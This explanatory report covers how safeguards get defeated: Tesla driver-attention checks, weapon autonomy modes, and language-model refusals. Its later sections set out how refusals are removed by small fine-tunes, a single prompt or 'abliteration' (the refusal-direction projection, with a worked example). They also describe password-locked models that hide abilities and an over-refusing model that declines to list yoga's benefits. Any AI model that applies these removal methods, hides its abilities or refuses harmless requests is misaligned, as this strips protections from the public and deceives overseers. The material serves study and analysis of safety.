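Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard. Omar Qazi, who runs Whole Mars Catalog, published videos of FSD drives in which he never touched the wheel and no warnings appeared, and Musk shared them. Electrek concludes that Qazi was evidently using a device to suppress the warnings, though he avoided questions about it. Tesla can also reduce the warnings itself through a hidden setting, which NHTSA has questioned. Electrek considers defeating the attention check arguably more dangerous than defeating the region lock. This seems right, because a driver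 who unlocks FSD in Seoul may still be watching the road, but hanging a weight on the wheel removes the main safeguard against inattention.

No one has published how many of the weights have been sold or how many drivers use them. Sales figures would also leave out drivers who defeat the check without buying anything, since resting a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone can satisfy a force sensor.

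### The 2023 recall and the 2024 query

NHTSA spent more than two years examining how drivers misused Autopilot. Its closing report, published in April 2024, covers 956 crashes up to August 2023. Investigators excluded about half, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the remaining 467 as follows.

- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had enough time to avoid.
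- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering function.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of these for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's check on driver attention was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. The crashes show that the check often failed without anyone tampering with it, but they don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA had no matching figure for the total distance driven on Autopilot.

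In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the recall. An over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

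On the day it published its closing report, NHTSA opened a query into whether this remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that had received the update, and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. In a letter to Tesla the following month, it counted 20 such crashes. That number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because two million cars will have some crashes under any remedy. Judging the update requires knowing whether crashes per kilometre driven on Autosteer fell, and NHTSA asked Tesla for data from before and after the update that could help answer this.

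The query also cited Tesla's statement to NHTSA that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. This is a problem regardless of the crash statistics, because a safeguard against inattentive driving has to work for drivers who find it annoying. If they can decline it or turn it off, the people most likely to need it are also the most likely to be without it.

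NHTSA had announced no conclusion by late 2025, and whether it has closed the query since then is unclear.

### Have unlocked cars crashed?

There is no public count of crashes in cars with an unlocked region gate. Schock reports no known accidents caused by the bypass, but attributes this to the police in one passage and to Electrek in another. Nobody has published how far the unlocked cars drove with FSD on, so a crash rate can't be calculated either.

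The lack of known crashes in South Korea is weak evidence that unlocked FSD is safe. If each of the 85 recorded attempts had succeeded and each car had then driven 1,000 kilometres on FSD, the total would be 85,000 kilometres. American police record about one crash for every 850,000 kilometres driven. At that rate, the expected number of crashes among the Korean cars would be 0.1. Even if unlocked FSD were ten times as dangerous as ordinary driving, the chance of no crashes would be about 37%.

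The same calculation gives another reason to doubt the Chinese figure. At the American rate, 100,000 cars driving 1,000 kilometres each would have had nearly 120 crashes. Either far fewer drivers unlocked their cars, or they used FSD very little, or crashes occurred and nobody connected them with the devices.

Investigators could easily miss that connection. NHTSA found that Tesla does not learn of every crash, even in ordinary cars, because it mostly receives data when an airbag or similar safety device fires, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to American police. A car kept offline may send no data. The owner can also unplug the unlocking device before the police arrive, and owners in South Korea have a reason to do so because they face up to two years in prison.

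## Can a weapon's autonomous mode be relied on to stay off?

Tesla owners who unlock FSD have to get past a lock that Tesla controls, but a weapon's crew may already control the switch. Some weapons can find and attack a target with no further help from a person. Whether they do depends on their **autonomy mode**, the setting that determines which steps of an attack run without fresh human approval. Where crews and commanders can change this setting themselves, only their orders, their training and the time they have to think keep autonomous attack switched off. There is no public count of how often anyone changes the mode. The evidence consists of a few incidents, and the accounts of the two most recent come from a manufacturer and from one side's investigators in a war.

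### From search to firing

An attack has five steps: a person or a machine searches an area, identifies what is there, selects a target, approves the attack and fires. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines for Ukraine, defines an autonomous unmanned system as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The definition doesn't list approval because somebody approves the launch instead, before anyone knows what the weapon will hit.

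| Mode | Last human decision | If the operator then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether to fire at this target | The weapon holds its fire |
| Lock-on | Which target the software should steer towards | The attack continues |
| Veto | Whether to stop an attack the software has begun | The weapon fires |
| Autonomous | Where and when to activate the weapon | The weapon attacks whatever fits its target description |

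The last column matters most when an enemy jams the radio link. A weapon in approval mode then does not fire, because the operator's approval cannot reach it. A weapon in veto mode fires even if the operator tries to stop it, so it can become autonomous in practice without anyone changing the setting.

A single stored value may be the only difference between a weapon's autonomous and non-autonomous modes. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) does not count a weapon as autonomous if its software finds and classifies a target but a person decides whether to engage. If somebody changes the setting that makes the software wait for that person, the weapon becomes autonomous, even though its camera, gun and recognition software are unchanged.

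### A turret sold with the choice built in

South Korea's Super aEgis II is a machine-gun turret that guards borders and military bases. Its sensors can detect a person 3,000 metres away by day and 2,200 at night, according to StrategyPage (2020), and a loudspeaker can warn the person to turn back. Normally the turret alerts an operator in a distant control room, who decides whether to shoot. It also has an automatic mode, in which software detects the intruder and fires the gun. The maker, DoDaam, and the South Korean military have tested that mode extensively, so the capability exists, though it is normally switched off.

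DoDaam says its customers chose to have a person confirm each shot. StrategyPage reports that most of the features that prevent accidental firing can be modified at a customer's request to allow automatic fire, so a buyer could choose differently. Several Persian Gulf states have bought the turret, and it is unclear whether a turret has ever fired on a person in automatic mode.

The turret has also failed to fire when ordered. In May 2020, after North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post, South Korean soldiers tried to return fire with a Super aEgis II by remote control, but it did not shoot. The army blamed a "system problem" and has not explained further. StrategyPage suggests that the sensors may not have detected anyone to aim at. Armies want safeguards that never block an ordered shot, as they did with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and a failure like this gives them a reason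 to prefer fewer checks.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, then launches missiles to intercept them. It has a semi-automatic mode, which gives the crew a larger part in each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system can fire unless the crew stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The system is automated because a crew may have very little time to react to an incoming missile.

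During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. In late March, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the shot killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, it misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the shot killed its pilot, Nathan White. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, including these two mistakes and nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot noticed a radar preparing to fire on him, fired first and disabled a Patriot battery.

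Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported early suspicion of the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, carried out the official inquiry, which is classified apart from a summary. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the friend-or-foe identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine the Patriot's data with that of other sensors. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) adds that the panel found the operating procedure largely automatic and the operators trained to trust the software.

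That training makes the mode setting less important than it appears, because a crew that approves whatever the software proposes will get much the same results in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode. In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery asked Army researchers to look into the losses because he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The American think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures, which fits the evidence better than blaming the mode alone.

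After the second loss, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, as The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* reports. The ban required only an order, not a redesign, so commanders could impose it immediately, and a later commander facing a barrage of missiles could lift it just as fast. The order didn't fix the misclassification, but it gave a person a chance to catch the mistake.

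### Ten drones in "Terminator" mode

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*). The source, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, they covered 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. Kokhanovskyy said that in this mode "everything it sees will be killed".

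Nobody saw the strikes, because the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). That is at most three or so targets for ten drones. The other drones may have missed, hit the same targets or found nothing, and without footage no one can rule out that they hit something else.

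UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that Kokhanovskyy's statements remain the only evidence. The military did not answer New Scientist's questions, according to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. On the other hand, he described a single test that his company has not repeated, and he claimed only a few casualties, which is a modest claim if he meant to advertise.

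CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, suggests how little outsiders would know. It describes operations as late as December 2024, months after the alleged test, yet concludes that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Either the test did not happen as described, or a well-connected researcher did not learn of it.

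Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. If this rule already applied in mid-2024, the test either broke it or had an exemption, and no official has said which. The rule is also less firm than it sounds, because Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media, and CSIS found that Ukrainian law and policy did not define the term.

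The government may be preparing to loosen its own rule. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that decision-makers were discussing this with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (September 2026) reported that the ministry had tested drones able to detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously. Six of the seven companies' systems passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase. Buying such drones does not break the rule, because they could still wait for approval, but the rule would then be the main thing keeping their autonomous mode off.

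### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that the drone was autonomous. They said operators had sent it to that petrol station, where software was to choose the final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

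Investigators inferred the mode from several clues (Meduza, 2026). The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Its contents were unencrypted, so investigators could see images of the terrain along the route and read code listing the kinds of object to attack.

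The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody approved the final target, because no approval could have reached the drone. It does not by itself show that software was choosing targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The evidence for software choosing targets is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The case is well supported for a wartime incident, though no neutral examiner has confirmed it.

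Nobody has shown that this drone ever had a supervised mode. Without an antenna, it could not have received an operator's approval in flight, so there was apparently no approval requirement to switch off. The deaths also seem to have resulted from a navigation failure rather than a mistaken choice of target. An operator watching through the camera might have steered the drone away from the building or called off the attack, but merely approving the propane tanks as the target would not have prevented the crash.

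### Why operators want the gate open

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software control more of an attack. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. An army short of soldiers and drones would lose a lot by switching such a feature off.

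But those figures are for navigation, usually after a person has chosen the target. In lock-on mode, the operator picks a vehicle while the link still works, and software steers the drone through the jamming. The average lock-on distance of Ukrainian software has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre, with up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. A longer lock-on distance therefore leaves more time for a civilian to walk into the area after the operator has chosen the target. Jamming still justifies this mode far better than it justifies a drone that searches an area on its own.

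Speed can also make human approval worthless without removing it. An operator who needs 20 seconds to check a proposed target can check three a minute. If the software proposes twelve a minute, the operator must let nine wait or spend only five seconds on each. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns of human safeguards "preserved in name" once there are more targets than anyone can review. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh quoted by UNITED24 Media, calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the AI. That seems too sweeping, since the pressure is weaker when targets are few and slow, as at a quiet border, and a commander can add operators or limit how many targets the software proposes.

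Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a way for a weapon to cope with jamming without gaining authority. Its permissions should shrink as soon as the evidence behind them fails, and return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent sensor has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, already requires a system that cannot finish an attack within its limits to stop or seek further operator input. Oktenli adds conditions for restoring permissions once the signal returns.

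Restoring a weapon's permission to fire needs its own rule. Suppose a weapon may fire only while its satellite position is reliable, and an enemy jams the signal for nine seconds out of every ten. If permission returns as soon as the signal does, the weapon may fire for six seconds in every minute, at times the enemy chooses. If the weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal first, permission never returns under this jamming. Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the target track and software version that justified it, so that an old approval cannot carry over to a new situation. Testers would attack the weapon with interference and record whether its permissions widen too early.

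One objection is that an enemy could then jam continuously and be safe from attack. Oktenli replies that a weapon which loses permission to fire can still navigate, track a target, relay data or return, and that it could still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agree. This makes the restriction less of a handicap, but a drone that needs fresh approval and cannot receive it will not attack, and a unit under fire will notice. The scheme can stop interference from accidentally widening a weapon's permissions, but it can't stop a commander who thinks it wastes too many drones from ordering a looser setting before launch. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that some commanders will come to see removing the human as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal approval.

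### What an inspector could check

An inspector who opened a supervised drone and an autonomous one might find the same camera, computer, antenna and explosive in both. A missing antenna, as in the Zaporizhzhia drones, suggests that no person can supervise the weapon after launch, but a drone with an antenna may still attack without a person's approval. Ukrainian companies also sell target recognition and navigation as separate modules, small chips with software and sometimes a camera, which fit anything from a cheap drone to a gun turret on a ground vehicle. A military unit could add a module after the inspector leaves, or install a software update that lets an existing one do more.

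A strike may also leave no record. A drone that cuts its link sends back no video or operator's log, and it usually destroys itself on impact. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that nobody can then verify what a jammed drone detected or targeted, and that the instructions entered before launch are the only remaining evidence of what its operators intended.

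That suggests keeping the log on the ground. A control station could record each drone's mode at launch, the area and kinds of target it may attack, and who approved these settings. For the log to be useful to outsiders, the station would have to sign and date each entry and promptly send a copy to somebody outside the unit. Otherwise the unit could rewrite the log after a bad strike. Such a log would have shown whether the ten drones near Chasiv Yar had permission to attack on their own, but not what they hit. It also would not show whether an operator had pressed "approve" without looking at the target, which was the weakness among the Patriot crews.

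Sealed software would help an inspector catch unapproved updates. The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the program on a weapon. This works only if the inspector can read the memory directly and does not rely on the weapon to report its own fingerprint. But if the approved program contains both a supervised and an autonomous mode, as the Super aEgis II's apparently does, a match doesn't show which one the crew will use. For the check to rule out autonomous use, the maker would have to remove the autonomous mode from the approved program.

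Armies also have a good reason to keep inspectors from reading the code. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its drone software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the target list only because the Russian developers had left it unencrypted, as Katola (2026) also notes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. If Russia encrypts the next version, outsiders will have little evidence beyond the missing antenna and the computer.

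A physical lock would be easier to inspect. The firing circuit could stay disconnected until the right code arrives from outside, as with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and an inspector could trace the wires. This could work for a fixed turret, which can receive approval through a buried cable that an enemy cannot jam by radio. On a drone, the lock would prevent an attack whenever the link failed when approval was needed, so the armies that want autonomy because of jamming have the most reason to refuse the lock.

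## Why does a little retraining remove a model's guardrails?

A language model has no separate circuit for dangerous answers that an engineer could disconnect, as they could with a turret's firing circuit. Its refusals and its knowledge share the same weights, and safety training mostly changes whether it answers. Someone who retrains the model therefore only has to undo its tendency to refuse, not teach it the forbidden subject, and a handful of examples can be enough.

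Researchers established most of this in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now out of date. Later work has complicated the explanation but found the same weakness in newer models.

### Refusing is separate from knowing

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared AI assistants with their **base models**, the versions before fine-tuning. The assistant's first choice for the next **token**, or word fragment, was usually one of the base model's top five, so fine-tuning had largely reordered options the base model already ranked highly.

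Safety training can leave a model's knowledge almost intact, depending on how developers do it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to refuse when they did not know the answer or when the request was unsafe. When the researchers taught the safety refusals last, the models refused as intended and kept their general ability and factual knowledge. When they taught the safety refusals first, the models lost much of that ability and knowledge.

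### Ten harmful examples, or none

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained two models that refused nearly all harmful requests: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, spread across 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after retraining.

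| Retraining examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 that stress obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A large harmless set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Another large harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Ten examples cannot teach a model the content of answers in 11 categories, so the model must have learned it mainly in earlier training. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Their test measured whether answers broke the rules, but not whether any instructions in them would work.

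The harmless training sets show that someone can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company might fine-tune a model as a school tutor and assume that its guardrails are still in place. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its refusals. If every example shows a request followed by an answer, the model gets no practice at refusing.

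More recent experiments have found the same effect in models released in 2024. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened two models' refusals, although training on harmful material weakened them more. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after harmless fine-tuning. This is a partial loss of safety, much smaller than deliberate attacks cause. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) undid safety training with a single training prompt. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* reports that this worked on 15 models.

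### The first few words of an answer

A little retraining is enough partly because safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that two safety-trained models opened about 96% of their answers to harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". When they made the base versions, which had no safety training, start with an apology and a refusal, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for one model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the other. So a model that has learned only to begin with a refusal can look almost completely safe.

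Safety training can also fail badly if the answer doesn't begin with a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it. As the supplied opening grew longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to over 50%.

A simplified calculation shows why this makes retraining so effective. Suppose a model opens 98% of its responses with a refusal, and none of those responses are harmful. Of the other 2%, 90% are harmful, so the overall rate of harmful responses is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If retraining cuts the refusal openings to 5% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

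When Qi and colleagues retrained a Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The retraining changed the model's word choices most at the start of its answers.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training concentrates on the opening words of a response. People who write example refusals usually put the refusal first, so the model learns to do the same. Developers also penalise large departures from the original model to keep it useful, which favours changing only a few words. Finally, each word a model produces depends on the earlier ones, so changing the first few is an efficient way to change the rest.

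Other explanations may hold at the same time. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training depends on a small part of the weights. It also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a fine-tuned model quickly reverts towards its original behaviour because it learned that behaviour from far more text.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cited the 2024 finding and did not survey the latest models. It also presented a model trained to assess a request before committing to an answer. The effect of safety training in that model was spread across the assessment, so developers can avoid concentrating it in the first few words.

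### A direction that governs refusal

Researchers can also suppress refusals without retraining, by changing the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

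**r** = **μ**(harmful) − **μ**(harmless)

Dividing **r** by its length gives **r̂**, a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. For any activity vector **x**, the dot product **r̂** · **x** measures how far **x** extends in that direction. Subtracting that part leaves a vector with no component along it:

**x′** = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**

In a simplified example, a model's vectors contain only two numbers, and their average is (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones.

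1. The difference **r** is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so **r̂** is (0.6, 0.8).
2. A particular harmful request produces the vector **x** = (6, 3). Its extent along **r̂** is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.
3. Removing that part gives **x′** = (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8).
4. As a check, 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × (−1.8) = 0, so nothing remains along **r̂**.

The same operation turns both averages into (0.8, −0.6). The averages then no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the particular request still differs from them in the remaining direction, which might represent its topic. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves almost everything else in place. But the operation also moved the harmless average, which is one way the removal can disturb ordinary answers.

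Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open-weight models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction greatly reduced their refusals. Adding **r** to the activity made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Because the researchers could turn refusal off and on, the direction appears to help cause refusals, not merely accompany them.

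Someone with a copy of the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, a technique known as **abliteration**. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. One edited Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests, but to 22.6% when it also received its developer's standard safety instructions. Those instructions are text placed before the conversation, so whoever runs the model can delete them.

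Later research has revised the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that they had different directions. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model's internal activity still marks the request as harmful.

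### Recovering an ability locked with a password

When a retrained model begins to answer harmful requests, it can be hard to prove that the training uncovered an existing ability rather than taught a new one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities the models already had. They trained capable models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

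For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, in some cases even when the researchers had locked each type with a different password.

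One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that a little training can uncover an ability the model already has. It also shows that a password learned in training protects much less than the code on a nuclear weapon, because the hidden skill stayed intact and the password affected only whether the model used it.

When the researchers trained a model on solutions from a mediocre one, its performance often stayed well below its hidden ability, however many solutions they used. So if a model's hidden ability exceeds anything safety testers can demonstrate, training it on their examples may reveal only part of that ability.

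The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without providing any examples. This recovered most of the performance in coding, but it relied on the locked model sometimes getting an answer right by itself. In maths, the locked model imitated such a poor performer that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward, so recovery was much less successful.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether locks are stronger when present from the start of training. In a toy task with very small models, these locks took two to four times as many examples to open as locks added by fine-tuning, but retraining still opened them. Natural hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these artificial ones, because the researchers had first trained most of the models to be especially good at the hidden task. They also did not try to protect the locks against retraining.

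### Does removing refusals damage the model?

Removing the guardrails sometimes damages the model's other abilities, which can leave it willing to help with harmful tasks but not much good at them. The damage varies widely and is often small. In the 2024 experiments, scores in general knowledge, science questions and maths changed by no more than 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. Scores on a test of resistance to common falsehoods fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

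The method used to remove refusals makes a large difference. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed refusals from six models in two ways, by fine-tuning on a dataset that included harmful examples and by removing a refusal direction.

| Average change across six models | Fine-tuning | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness, relative to the original | −13.4% | −2.2% |
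| False answers to general questions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries with factual errors | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

One model's score for following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning, but was 80.3 after direction removal. The drop may be due as much to the training material as to the loss of refusals, since most of the examples were unrelated text. In Halloran's tests, direction removal also made all six models at least slightly more useful for cyberattacks, while fine-tuning made three of them less useful.

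Maths seems to be the ability most at risk from abliteration. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) found that scores on a school maths test rose by as much as 1.51 points or fell by as much as 18.81, depending on the model and the editing method. A loss that large would matter to anyone using the model for technical work, but an attacker can test several versions and keep the best.

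In a larger comparison, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) produced 42 edited versions of ten models. Their average scores across five tests of ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some edits outside this group did more damage. One lowered the average score of Gemma-4-31B, a model Google released in April 2026, by 21.4 points and its score on a coding test by 53 points. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that all 21 models they tested could lose their safeguards with only a limited loss of ability.

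Researchers now use edited models as experimental controls. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions whose refusals have been removed, to measure what models lose through safety training in different languages. This comparison assumes that the edit leaves knowledge and instruction-following intact. That is often reasonable, but given the losses in maths and coding, researchers need to check it for each model.

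Removing refusals also does not add knowledge the model lacked. Young's 2026 paper cites a study in which direction removal raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Are newer models harder to alter?

The developer of a newer editing method has reported that removing a refusal direction works less and less well on recent models. The newer method adjusts the weights without looking for a direction. Young's 2026 paper tested the claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. Another AI model judged how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused after editing.

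The results did not show a consistent trend. After direction removal, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more often than the older one. With the newer method, it refused between 26 points less and 34 points more often. Repeating an edit with a different random starting point typically changed the result by about 9 points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

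The clearest increase in resistance was in OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, but it did not extend to every method. After one form of direction removal, the older OLMo model refused 3.6% of the harmful requests and the newer one refused 65.0%. The newer method lowered the newer model's refusal rate to 10.8%, and an edited version that somebody had already published refused only 0.7%.

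The same was true of Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. The original refused 89.9% of the requests, Young's best edited version refused 14.0%, and a published version refused 1.4% with almost no change in average ability. These comparisons suggest that a limited test can overstate a model's resistance, because other people may spend longer on the edit or accept larger changes to the model.

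Models that reason step by step before answering may be harder to alter. Halloran found that direction removal cut refusals by an average of 74.4% in three ordinary models but by only 29.3% in their reasoning counterparts. The gap was smaller with fine-tuning, which cut refusals by 62.3% in the ordinary models and 45.3% in the reasoning models. Before any editing, each reasoning model refused fewer harmful requests than its ordinary counterpart. Young switched reasoning off in the 2026 tests, so they can't show whether reasoning makes the newest models harder to alter.

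## How many unlocked models are in circulation, and what can they do?

Unlocked models are open-weight models whose refusals somebody has removed. People often share them on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Heretic is a free program that removes refusals automatically.

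The tagged models make up about 0.2% of the site. This share is the July count divided by the 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that each hold a model) that a security researcher scanned on 26 November, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). It is rough because the dates differ and the total includes models that don't produce text.

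### Why the counts differ

The July figure relies on publishers' tags, so it leaves out untagged unlocked models. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched more widely, using dozens of keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and going through everything that prolific publishers had posted. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and accepted 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

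Of those 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 contain original unlocked models. Another 8,164 contain compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and the rest contain blends of several models or datasets for training new ones.

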